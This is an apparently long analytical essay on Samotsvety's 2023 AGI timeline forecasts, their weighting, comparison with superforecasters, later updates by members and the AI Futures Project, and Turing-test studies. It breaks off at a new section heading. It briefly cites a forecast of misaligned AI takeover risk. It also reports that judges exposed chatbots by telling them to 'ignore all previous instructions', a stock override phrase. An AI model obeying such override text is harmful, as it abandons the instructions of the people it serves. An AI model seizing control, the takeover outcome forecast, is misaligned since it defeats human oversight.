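Samotsvety warned readers in 2023 that its record came mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that were settled within 12 months. The shortest AGI question, on arrival by 2030, covered about seven years.

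The research that made superforecasters famous has the same limit. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes the tournament the project won, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of its questions concerned geopolitical events more than a month but less than a year away, and the organisers chose questions with a reasonable answer between 10% and 90%. One question was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. A forecaster can start by counting incidents in earlier years, and will know the answer within months. After a few hundred such questions, they can see which of their habits lead to mistakes.

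Forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to count and had received no feedback on forecasts of it. Some of their forecasting skill probably carries over anyway. Good forecasters are used to thinking in probabilities and checking that their answers are consistent. The members' median years did fit their probabilities well, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong by decades.

### How Epoch AI's staff rated the group

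The best argument for giving the group extra weight is that its members had both a strong record and more knowledge of AI than most forecasters. They had spent weeks on Carlsmith's report, and about five of the 2022 forecasters had some expertise in AI. That combination seems to have impressed Epoch AI, which rated Samotsvety's forecast the best of five judgement-based forecasts in its literature review.

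Eight members of Epoch AI's staff produced the ratings. For each forecast, they estimated the probability that the people behind it were well calibrated on this problem. Epoch AI scaled each person's five answers so that they added up to 1, then averaged them:

| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest and highest | AGI or TAI by 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 and 0.55 | 28% | 60% |
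| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 and 0.40 | 29% | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 0.05 and 0.47 | 15% | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 and 0.25 | 24% | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey of researchers | 0.08 | 0.01 and 0.18 | 12% | 40% |

The weights show which forecasts the staff preferred, but not whether they thought any of them was good. Someone who gave Samotsvety an 8% chance of being well calibrated, and the other four chances that added up to 12%, would give it a weight of 0.40. So would someone who gave it 80% and the others a total of 120%. The 0.40 therefore does not mean that the staff saw a 40% chance of the group being well calibrated.

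Five of the eight Epoch AI staff who rated the forecasts gave Samotsvety their highest weight, while two preferred Cotra and one preferred Metaculus. Epoch AI attributed the high ratings for Samotsvety and Metaculus to most of the staff knowing both and having fairly high trust in their forecasting ability. The ratings are therefore based largely on the same competition record and add little independent evidence. The staff also knew the group personally to some extent. Samotsvety called them "colleagues", and Yagudin commented on the review before it was published.

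The staff had probably also chosen their ratings before the 2023 forecasts existed, because Epoch AI first published the review four days before the group met. If so, they were endorsing the forecasters without having seen the new forecasts.

The high rating made little difference to Epoch AI's combined forecast. If we remove Samotsvety and rescale the other weights, the combined probability falls by about three percentage points for 2030 and two for 2050. The main reason is that Metaculus users had given almost the same answers as Samotsvety. Their probabilities for AGI by 2030, 2050 and 2100 were 29%, 63% and 83%, and Samotsvety's published figures were 31%, 63% and 81%. Samotsvety's members may well have had the Metaculus numbers in mind, since several of them also forecast there and the group took its definition of AGI from another question on the site, though the two groups might have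 reached the same view separately.

### Lifland's ranking of sources

When Lifland published the 2022 forecasts, the post included a personal ranking of whose forecasts of existential risk from AI to trust, from most to least:

1. Individuals with great judgement who have spent a huge amount of time on the subject, such as Cotra and Carlsmith.
2. Samotsvety's pooled forecasts.
3. Pooled forecasts from superforecasters.
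4. AI experts with great judgement who haven't spent much time forecasting the risk. Lifland was least sure about this group and could imagine placing it as high as second.
5. Everything else, including Metaculus and large surveys of AI researchers, which deserved little weight.

Samotsvety printed Lifland's admission of bias next to the third item, but he was still "pretty confident based on personal experience" that the group was better than superforecasters in general.

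When a reader asked in the comments whether this applied only to certain topics, such as AI, Lifland said he thought it applied generally, though probably especially to AI. As evidence, he said that all three founders had outperformed at least a few superforecasters on INFER, and he gave two examples of questions on which superforecasters had done badly. Before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters had put the chance that it would not invade at 84%, while Lifland had put it at 55%. Superforecasters had also underestimated the Delta wave of COVID-19.

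An unconvinced commenter replied that anyone can find mistakes by an elite group if they choose the questions afterwards, and that a fair comparison would need a list of questions chosen in advance. Lifland agreed and liked the idea of a tournament between Samotsvety and the superforecasters. A superforecaster in the same thread thought Samotsvety was close to ideal in the effort it put into questions, but said it had less diverse members than Good Judgment or Metaculus and less sophisticated methods of pooling forecasts.

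Lifland's ranking, which placed Cotra above the group, was about risk. If we also applied it to timing, we would give her forecast more weight than the group's. She gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, half the group's figure for AGI. Their forecasts for 2050 were much closer.

Lifland told readers to treat the forecasts as "a few data points among many".

### Eight forecasts from one discussion

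The eight forecasts in the 2023 post may make Samotsvety look more confident in early AGI than the whole group was, because the members most interested in AI may have been the most likely to take part. Samotsvety's team page lists sixteen people, though it has entries from as late as April 2024, so the group may have had up to sixteen members at the time of the post. If eight more members had taken part and given AGI an average chance of 15% by 2030, the overall average would have been 23% instead of 31%.

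Lifland's 2022 check, in which members from outside EA gave slightly lower 20-year forecasts, doesn't settle this. It tested for the influence of EA, and someone can be fascinated by AI without any connection to EA.

The eight forecasters had also read the same report and discussed the question together, so their errors were probably related. A standard formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that n people make errors of about the same size, and that ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical. The average of their forecasts is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasts:

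n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For eight people, the results are:

| Correlation between errors | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent number of independent forecasters | 8 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI, but even a moderate one leaves the group with the equivalent of two or three independent opinions.

RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The Making of a Top Forecaster* reports that teams who debated their forecasts did better in the Good Judgment Project than people who worked alone. It also quotes Sempere, who says the three founders picked two questions each week, researched them independently, and then discussed them for about an hour. Their estimates before the discussion rarely matched. Researching separately first keeps the estimates partly independent. Samotsvety did not say whether its members followed the same routine for AGI or wrote down their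 numbers before the meeting.

### The short-term forecasts that stayed private

The group could have used short-term forecasts to let outsiders test its judgement of AI without waiting decades. On the day the 2023 forecasts came out, a commenter called MichaelStJules asked whether members were also making forecasts about AI over shorter periods, such as one year. These would help readers decide how much weight to give the group and each forecaster on this subject. The results might also help the members improve their long-range forecasts.

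In a reply under Samotsvety's *Update*, Yagudin said he had written down his expectations for the next generation of language models and encouraged others in the group to do the same, but did not intend to share his on the forum. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven weeks later, so readers could soon have checked at least some of those expectations if they had been published.

Samotsvety had published accuracy scores for geopolitics and technology in general, but no separate group record for AI. An outsider in 2023 couldn't tell whether the group was better or worse at forecasting AI than other good forecasters. This is a serious gap for a group whose admirers praise its openness about accuracy. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told Vox that he admired the members' "commitment to scoring their own accuracy".

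The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament also made short-term forecasts of how much computation developers would use to train AI. Some of those forecasts have already proved wrong, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. That is a good reason to trust the superforecasters' AGI forecasts less. Samotsvety avoided similar errors partly because it published fewer forecasts that could be proved wrong.

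### The superforecasters who said 1%

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, provides the most revealing comparison with Samotsvety. One of its questions was whether Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. Hadshar reports the median answers, which the forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022:

| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
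| Tournament superforecasters (27 to 32 people) | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| Tournament AI experts (5 people) | 9% | 46% | 87% |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The superforecasters and Samotsvety nearly agreed on the chance of AGI by 2100, so they disagreed mostly about timing. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' medians imply a 27% chance that it comes by 2050, and Samotsvety's averages imply 78%. Even Samotsvety's lowest individual forecast for 2050 was 44%, more than twice the superforecasters' median.

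The difference in definitions can't explain the whole gap between the superforecasters and Samotsvety. Bostrom might be slow to recognise AGI, or might set a higher standard than a Turing test. But the follow-up survey used almost the same definition as Samotsvety's from 2022, and the superforecasters still gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, while Samotsvety had given it 32% by 2042.

The release of ChatGPT can't explain all of the difference either. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed and two months before Samotsvety's second round, but Samotsvety made its 32% forecast in September 2022, before either group of forecasters had seen ChatGPT.

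A record of accurate short-term forecasts does not by itself lead people to Samotsvety's conclusions. The tournament's superforecasters had similar records and thought AGI by 2030 was extremely unlikely. The reason to trust Samotsvety's forecast more than theirs would have to be the group's greater knowledge of AI, but the tournament's AI experts were also more sceptical than Samotsvety about the near future. In the follow-up survey, the median estimate among 23 of these experts was a 20% chance of AGI by 2070.

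The superforecasters' agreement should also count for less. They discussed their answers in teams, and the spread of their forecasts on the Bostrom question shrank by 42% during the tournament, while the spread among the AI experts roughly tripled. On the other hand, the tournament rewarded accuracy and persuasive written reasons, and Samotsvety's members had published almost no reasons for their numbers.

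Someone who trusts both groups equally still has to decide how to average their forecasts for 2030, which are 1% and 31%. The plain average is 16%, while the geometric mean of odds is 6%. The choice of method hardly affected the results within Samotsvety, but it matters a great deal here because the two groups are so far apart.

If both groups had answered the same question, 16% would also be the dividing line between them. The forecast closer to the true probability has the better expected Brier score, so Samotsvety's would be better if the true chance of AGI by 2030 was above 16%, and the superforecasters' would be better if it was below. The arrival of AGI by 2030 would be strong evidence for Samotsvety's forecast over the superforecasters', since it would be 31 times as likely under Samotsvety's. Its failure to arrive would barely count against Samotsvety, because that would be only 1.4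 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast.

In 2023, the group's forecast was a good reason to take AGI by 2030 seriously, because careful people with excellent records had studied the question and given it a 31% chance. It was a much weaker reason to believe the chance was 31% rather than 10% or 50%. Superforecasters have since moved somewhat closer to the group's view. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), their median year for a demanding form of AGI was 2047, assuming it arrives at all.

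### How other writers passed the numbers on

Many readers know the forecasts only from summaries, some of which contain mistakes. For example, 80,000 Hours gives Samotsvety's chance of AGI by 2030 as about 28%, but the group published 31%. The 28% matches Atkinson's recalculation, which Epoch AI used in its review. The difference hardly affects 80,000 Hours' main use of the forecast, which is to infer a 25% chance of AGI by about 2029, because a straight line between the group's published figures for 2026 and 2030 gives almost the same date.

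More importantly, a table in the article wrongly says that Samotsvety used the "same definition" as Metaculus forecasters, who were predicting an AI that met four conditions, including skill at handling physical objects. Samotsvety's test was a conversation. The table also lists the tournament's superforecasters under that definition and says they gave AGI a 25% chance by 2047. Readers will therefore attribute the 18-year gap between Samotsvety and the superforecasters entirely to disagreement about AI, when some of it may come from the wording of the questions. The article also calls all of Samotsvety's members superforecasters, although only some of them hold the title.

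Dilmegani misdates Samotsvety's forecasts by three years in *AGI/Singularity*, a page on the technology site AIMultiple updated on 9 November 2026. Dilmegani writes that eight Samotsvety forecasters updated their predictions "In January 2026" and gives their 10%, 50% and 90% dates as 2026, 2041 and 2164. Those are the averages from January 2023, and the page's own reference links to the 2023 post. The error makes an old forecast look like the group's response to three more years of progress in AI. Dilmegani also gives a 10% chance of AGI "in 2026" rather than by 2026, as though the forecasters had been talking about the year ahead.

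AISafety.info, a site that answers questions about the risks of AI, misleads its readers in a less obvious way. Its article *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?* reports that Samotsvety gave a 50% probability of AGI by 2041 "with a standard deviation of 9 years". The same sentence appears in versions with figures from June 2024 and July 2025. The number is correct, but it measures how far apart the members' median years were. Most readers will take it as the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, and picture a bell curve centred on 2041. That curve would give very different probabilities from those the group published:

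| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve with a standard deviation of 9 years | 11% | 84% | Almost 100% |
| Samotsvety's published averages | 31% | 63% | 81% |

The bell curve understates the group's forecast for 2030 by a factor of almost three and leaves out the 19% chance the group gave to AGI arriving after 2100 or never.

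## How have members changed their estimates since 2023?

Eli Lifland has published the fullest record of any member. In July 2022, his median year for AGI was about 2050. By November 2026, he and his co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually everything would arrive before 2028. Sentinel, an organisation that Nuño Sempere co-founded, has also moved its date earlier.

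These are the views of one member and of a separate organisation. Samotsvety's latest known group forecasts of when AGI will arrive are still those from January 2023. Because they were anonymous, outsiders can compare a member's later statements only with the group's average.

### Lifland's median year from 2021 to January 2026

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research organisation best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent within a few years. In January 2026 he and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo listed their past forecasts to correct mistakes in the press. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives these medians for Lifland:

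| Date of forecast | Median year | Years away | Lifland's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2060 | 39 | Held views close to Holden Karnofsky's; assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates |
| July 2022 | 2050 | 28 | Had badly underestimated AI's progress on MATH (competition problems) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) |
| January 2024 | 2038 | 14 | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4, and perhaps Ajeya Cotra's own move to earlier dates |
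| Mid-2024 | 2035 | 11 | Partly time spent around people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | 2032 | 8 | A draft forecasting model gave earlier dates than expected; AI did better than expected on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
| April 2025 | 2031 | 6 | Two versions of the model gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| July 2025 | 2033 | 8 | Corrections to the model, and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down |
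| November 2025 | 2035 | 10 | Early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | 2035 | 9 | The new model, with personal adjustments |

Lifland's median fell by 12 years between July 2022 and January 2024, more than in any later interval, and he no longer remembers exactly why. The record has no entry between those dates, so it doesn't show what he thought when the group met in January 2023. His median may have fallen gradually, or it may have dropped suddenly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

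The entries also use different definitions. Karnofsky's 2021 probabilities were for transformative AI, while the recent entries are for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is a demanding standard, so the change in definition probably hides some of Lifland's shift towards earlier dates.

Lifland's median moved four years later during 2025, mostly because the forecasters found problems in their earlier modelling, rather than because AI progress was disappointing. In April 2025 he had distrusted the model's dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder and chosen 2030 himself, with AGI a year after that. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a new model that made the organisation's median for full coding automation roughly three to five years later, mainly because it better accounts for how AI speeds up AI research.

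The reason for the mid-2024 entry raises the question of how independent Lifland's forecasts are. In January 2024, when he and Kokotajlo were starting the first draft of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median was 2027 and Lifland's was 2038. By April 2025, Kokotajlo had moved to 2028 and Lifland to 2031. The gap had shrunk from eleven years to three, mostly because Lifland's median moved earlier. The medians would look the same whether he had learned from a colleague who had studied the subject for longer or drifted towards the opinion of the people around him.

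The organisation's website originally displayed results based on Lifland's assumptions, and several newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's view. The newspapers also compared the year that Kokotajlo had once thought most likely with a later median. The most likely year usually comes before the median, because AGI could arrive many decades after that year but not many decades before it, so the comparison exaggerated how far Kokotajlo had moved.

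### Three milestones and how they relate to AGI

Since 2025, Lifland and his colleagues have mostly forecast specific milestones instead of "AGI":

| Milestone | When AI reaches it | Compared with Samotsvety's 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Much narrower, since it covers only programming |
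| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without any AI | Narrower, since it covers only AI research |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | More demanding in ability, but need not pass for human |

A company could reach the Automated Coder milestone while its human engineers were still better than the AI at some tasks, provided that losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers.

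Top-Expert-Dominating AI is the closest of the three to AGI, and the AI Futures Project treats the two as the same in its charts. Samotsvety's 2023 definition compared the AI with a top-5% human who could consult experts, so an AI that matched the experts themselves would surely count if the definition is read "in spirit". On that reading, anyone's date for AGI should be no later than their date for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

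The first two milestones matter to a forecast of AGI because an AI that can do the work of AI researchers can help build its successors, which may speed up progress. But an AI could meet either milestone and still be poor at law, medicine or conversation.

### Earlier dates in April and August 2026

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030. He also moved his median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2033.

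The forecasters thought the best single piece of evidence was the "time horizon" that the evaluation group METR measures. This is how long people take to do the coding tasks that AI can complete with a given success rate. Lifland had estimated that the horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now put it at every 4.5 months. At the new rate, the horizon grows about 6.3-fold in a year instead of 4.5-fold.

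Coding agents had also become much more popular. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. The forecasters gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that research would soon be automated, but noted that many other researchers disagreed.

By August, the forecasters had become dissatisfied with relying on time horizons, because nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to forecast the milestone. One used the revenue of the leading AI company, and the other, which the forecasters preferred, used "uplift", or how many times faster software engineers work with AI than without it.

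Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus 1, the extra speed from AI, grows exponentially:

months to Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (current uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The extra speed (the uplift minus 1) must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. Lifland thought the doubling time was longer. A doubling time of eight months, for example, gives June 2029.

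The full model is more complicated, and each forecaster adjusts its output. Lifland's final forecast gave an Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, 50% by January 2030 and 90% by October 2070. The 40-year gap between the last two dates shows that he still considered very slow progress a serious possibility. Kokotajlo's 90% date was April 2030, three months after Lifland's median.

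In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland said he had added time for unknown mistakes in the model, though less than in 2025, and for a possible shortage of training data. He expected the step from an Automated Coder to more general AI to be faster than in the model, because AI would also help design and produce computer chips and automate other parts of the economy. The forecasters tried to choose their numbers without seeing the resulting dates, to avoid steering the model towards their existing views, but Lifland had looked at results from the simple version before choosing his numbers for uplift.

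### The METR estimate that changed their minds in November

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts much further in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's August forecast for an Automated Coder implied only about a 20% chance by the end of 2027, assuming the probability rose steadily between his 10% and 50% dates.

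The authors' estimates of the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Lifland's estimate was therefore at least 35%, even though his median for the same milestone had been 2035 in January.

The biggest influence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical pace. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and his co-authors calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Raising 2 to the power of 0.8 gives about the same figure. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's range, so AI's true effect could be quite modest or much larger than they assumed.

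To speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, AI would usually have to speed up employees' work by considerably more. This is because research also depends on computing power for experiments, and more productive employees don't automatically get more of it.

Even with Kokotajlo's assumptions, the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance that, by November 2026, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR estimated. In August the forecasters had judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, but METR's estimate implied that AI's contribution to research was now five months ahead of the scenario.

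The authors then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI can do | Late 2027 |
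| Extend the growth in how much speed-up each gain in general AI ability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of AI that improves AI software | Sometime in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. Several of them draw on data from one company, Anthropic, and some of that data comes from employees' estimates of their own productivity. The authors acknowledged that these estimates may be too optimistic. Davidson's model gives 2027 only if AI can set off explosive progress through better software alone, without more or better chips. On the other hand, most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration as AI takes over more of the research, which could make their dates too late.

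The last method also has a problem, because a model that gives an observation less than a 4% chance may have the wrong structure. Keeping only the runs that match the observation selects those with the most extreme assumptions and still relies on that structure to predict what happens next. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later.

They wrote the post quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that it might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions, and they called their explanation of the model's failure highly preliminary. Lifland habitually added time to his forecasts to allow for unknown mistakes, which had seemed wise after 2025. This time the evidence suggested an error in the direction he was less used to, with the model predicting progress that was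 too slow.

The same post called for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development, so readers might suspect that the authors had a motive for alarming forecasts. Their record offers some reassurance, because in 2025 they had published later dates even though this made the title of *AI 2027* look wrong and led to mocking headlines.

### Forecasts that assume no slowdown

Lifland's recent forecasts differ from the group's 2023 forecasts partly because, in August 2026, he and his colleagues decided to forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as was technically feasible. Until then, they had never settled whether to allow for government intervention, and some of them had assumed there would be none.

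Samotsvety's 2023 forecasts had no such condition. They allowed for a war over Taiwan, for example. If there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would delay Top-Expert-Dominating AI beyond 2027, a 50% forecast that assumes no slowdown falls to 40% without that assumption.

This correction is too small to explain the change in Lifland's views. Lowering a forecast from 50% to 10% would require an 80% chance of a slowdown that prevented the milestone from arriving in time.

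### Sempere's scepticism and the group's forecasts in 2024

Sempere published his sceptical essay on existential risk from AI in January 2023, the month of the group's second round. He thought the risk was important but objected to very high estimates of it, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He distrusted how arguments for danger get selected and spread, as well as long chains of reasoning built on imprecise concepts. He also worried about how the community of people concerned with AI formed its beliefs.

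Most of the objections in Sempere's essay apply to the step from AGI to catastrophe. The essay is not a forecast that AGI is far away, and someone could share its doubts about catastrophe while expecting AGI soon. The objections therefore give little indication of which dates Sempere had in mind when he took part in the group's discussion.

Samotsvety's members forecast AI together again in October 2024, but as one of several possible catastrophes. Samotsvety (2024) published estimates from Sempere, Lifland, Jonathan Mann, Vidur Kapur, Tolga Bilge and two newer contributors, Jack Chen and Chinmay Ingalavi. They estimated the chance that each kind of catastrophe would directly kill more than a million people in any one year of the next ten. Six of them gave estimates for AI, which were published without names: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The geometric mean of the odds was 9.7%, while a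 plain average would have been 17%.

One forecaster's comment includes a date for artificial superintelligence (ASI), which usually means AI far more capable than any human. This person gave ASI a 40% chance within ten years, then a 70% chance of a million deaths in a year if it arrived and 20% if it did not. The total is:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

This matches the highest of the six answers, so the comment probably came from the most worried forecaster. This person gave a 40% chance of superintelligence by October 2034, while the group's January 2023 averages imply about a 39% chance of AGI by then. Since superintelligence is much harder to build than AGI, this person expected faster progress than the average member did in 2023. They may already have expected it then, because members' answers in 2023 varied a lot.

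Another comment gives no number and reads "Superintelligence soon and quite dangerous". At the low end, one forecaster wrote of moving back and forth between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking the geometric mean. That is about 2%, which matches one of the six answers. The low answers don't show when forecasters expect AGI, since someone could give 1% while expecting safe AGI within a few years. For more on AI, the post referred readers to the group's forecasts from 2022 and 2023, which were then about two years old.

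### Sentinel moves from 2031 to about 2028

Sentinel watches the news for early signs of global catastrophes. Its software goes through millions of news items a week, language models pick out the ones that might matter, and forecasters estimate what could follow. Sentinel describes its foresight team as top forecasters from Samotsvety. *Sentinel Funding Memo* (Sempere and Sur, 2024), written by Sentinel's two founders, names Sempere as head of foresight. Reletter's *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* lists Sempere, Bilge, Kapur and someone using the name "belikewater" as the newsletter's writers.

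Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026), an article on AI's growing role in AI research. The article appeared nine days after Lifland's November update. If both groups reacted to the same evidence about research at Anthropic, their agreement is weaker evidence for an earlier date than if they had reached their conclusions independently.

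The new date is 13 years earlier than the average median year from Samotsvety's 2023 round, but the two dates may refer to different things. Sentinel doesn't define superhuman AI in the description of its newsletter. The term could mean AI that beats most professionals, AI that beats every expert, or something far beyond either. If it has one of the last two meanings, Sentinel's forecasters would presumably expect AGI in the 2023 sense even sooner. "About 2028" may also be the year they consider most likely rather than a median.

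Sentinel is also a different group. It draws on Samotsvety's best-known forecasters, but some Samotsvety members are not on its team, so its date is not a new Samotsvety forecast. Sentinel says its foresight team works on the timescales that best suit human judgement, with questions such as whether a current crisis will escalate. When superhuman AI will arrive is a less familiar kind of question, even if the forecast date is only two years away.

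### Are the public forecasters typical?

Of the eleven people who forecast in 2022, Lifland, Sempere and Bilge have the most visible roles in this later work. Kapur joined for the 2023 round. All four now write regularly about AI or other global catastrophes, and Bilge also works on AI policy for the campaign group ControlAI. People who think AGI is close have more reason to take such jobs and to write about AGI than people who think it is far off.

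Lifland's views on timing were typical of the group in 2022. That July, he gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2050. Interpolating linearly between those estimates gives about a third by September 2042, close to the group's pooled 32%. He differed more from the group on risk, giving a 35% chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, compared with the group's 25%.

He has spent years building models of AI progress with colleagues who expected AGI earlier than he did, while Greg Justice was studying business and Mann was working in finance. His forecasts may therefore be better informed than theirs, but they are now a poor guide to the other members' views.

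The group's current average depends heavily on the members who haven't given new estimates. In 2023, eight forecasts averaged 31% for AGI by 2030. If one forecaster moved from 31% to 75% and the other seven stayed where they were, the average would rise to 36.5%. If four moved that far, it would rise to 53%.

Most members have probably moved their estimates somewhat earlier, because they could all see the same progress in AI. But the forecasts from Lifland and Sentinel don't show what Yagudin, Leibowich, Justice, Stafforini, Cambeiro or Hickman now believe. Mann contributed to the 2024 list of catastrophes, but the answers are unnamed, so his view of AI is as hard to identify as it was in 2023.

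## How do the 2023 probabilities look at the end of 2026?

In January 2023, the group's average forecast gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and less than four weeks of 2026 remain. AI has not yet changed the world as much as the 2022 definition requires. It is less clear whether AI could pass the test in the 2023 definition, because published studies have used easier tests. If AGI does not arrive this month and we ignore everything else that has happened since 2023, the group's 31% chance of AGI by 2030 falls to about 23%. But AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, which is a reason to raise that figure.

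### Was the 10% forecast wrong?

Samotsvety gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2026, and so a 90% chance of not arriving by then. If 2026 ends without AGI, the group's forecast will get a Brier score of 0.01. A forecaster who said 1% would get a better score, 0.0001, but the outcome would be only 1.1 times as likely under their forecast as under Samotsvety's (99% against 90%), so it would hardly help us choose between them.

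Even several misses would be weak evidence of poor calibration, because a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten unrelated events a 10% chance each has a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen. Six of Samotsvety's eight forecasters gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by a date in 2025 or 2026, but they were all forecasting the same event, so their forecasts provide only one test.

### Could today's AI pass the test?

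The 2023 definition requires only that someone has developed a system capable of passing, so AGI could in theory have arrived without anyone noticing. The best evidence comes from experiments in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and an AI, then decides which is human. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, used American students and online workers as judges. They first released their results in 2025, including the 73% for GPT-4.5 that the trader on Manifold cited. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, recruited people at a New Zealand university and set no time limit. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran their test in Finnish, expecting the AI to do worse than in English.

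| Study | AI | Length of game | Games | Judges who took the AI for the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen | GPT-4.5 | Up to 5 minutes | 254 | 73% |
| Jones and Bergen, second test | GPT-5 | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 14 minutes on average | 37 | 3% |
| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | 30 to 100 minutes | 36 | 44%, with another 8% undecided |

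GPT-4-Turbo is the oldest of the four models, which probably explains part of its poor result. Its instructions may explain more. Temtsin and colleagues told it to answer formally, in no more than two sentences, while Jones and Bergen told their models to act like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 fooled only 36% of judges. Segersven and Henttonen asked their model to write its own instructions, so that its success would depend less on the researchers' skill.

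Many judges relied on the wrong clues. In the Finnish test, judges cited colloquial language as a sign of a human 23 times. They were right twice and wrong 15 times. They did better when they considered what language models can and can't do. Jones and Bergen's judges mostly made small talk. The few who typed nonsense, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions, were the most accurate.

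An expert adviser would presumably recommend such tricks from the start, but neither team gave its judges an adviser. Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew more about language models were no more accurate, but those judges had rated their own knowledge. The researchers left tests with experts, rewards for accuracy and conversations of an hour or more to future work. The Finnish games were long, but the judges asked only about five questions each. Segersven and Henttonen mention an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. Judges with specialist knowledge may therefore be much harder to fool, but the models tested are all older than the best ones of late 2026.

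The quality of the judges matters especially because Samotsvety's pass mark is low. Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, and 27% of the online workers took it for the human. If each judge had compared ELIZA with six humans, and it had an independent 27% chance of winning each comparison, about 52% of judges would have ranked it above at least two humans, which is enough to pass. But a judge who mistakes ELIZA for a human once is probably more likely to do so again, so it might still fail. The forecasters can't have meant a test that ELIZA could almost pass, so they must have had much better judges in mind.

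The Metaculus question on which the group based its definition requires expert judges and at least two hours of conversation. In February 2025, Metaculus users' median date for an AI to pass was February 2029, with a 50% chance that it would happen between July 2026 and November 2033. By October 2025, the estimate was 10 May 2029, from 175 forecasters. Jones and Bergen had released their first results between February and October, but the estimated date still moved three months further away. The forecasters evidently saw a five-minute test with ordinary judges as weak evidence about a two-hour test with experts.

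Metaculus also has two questions about AI that meets several conditions at once. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first general AI, which must meet harder conditions, in November 2030.

### Can AI replace human workers?

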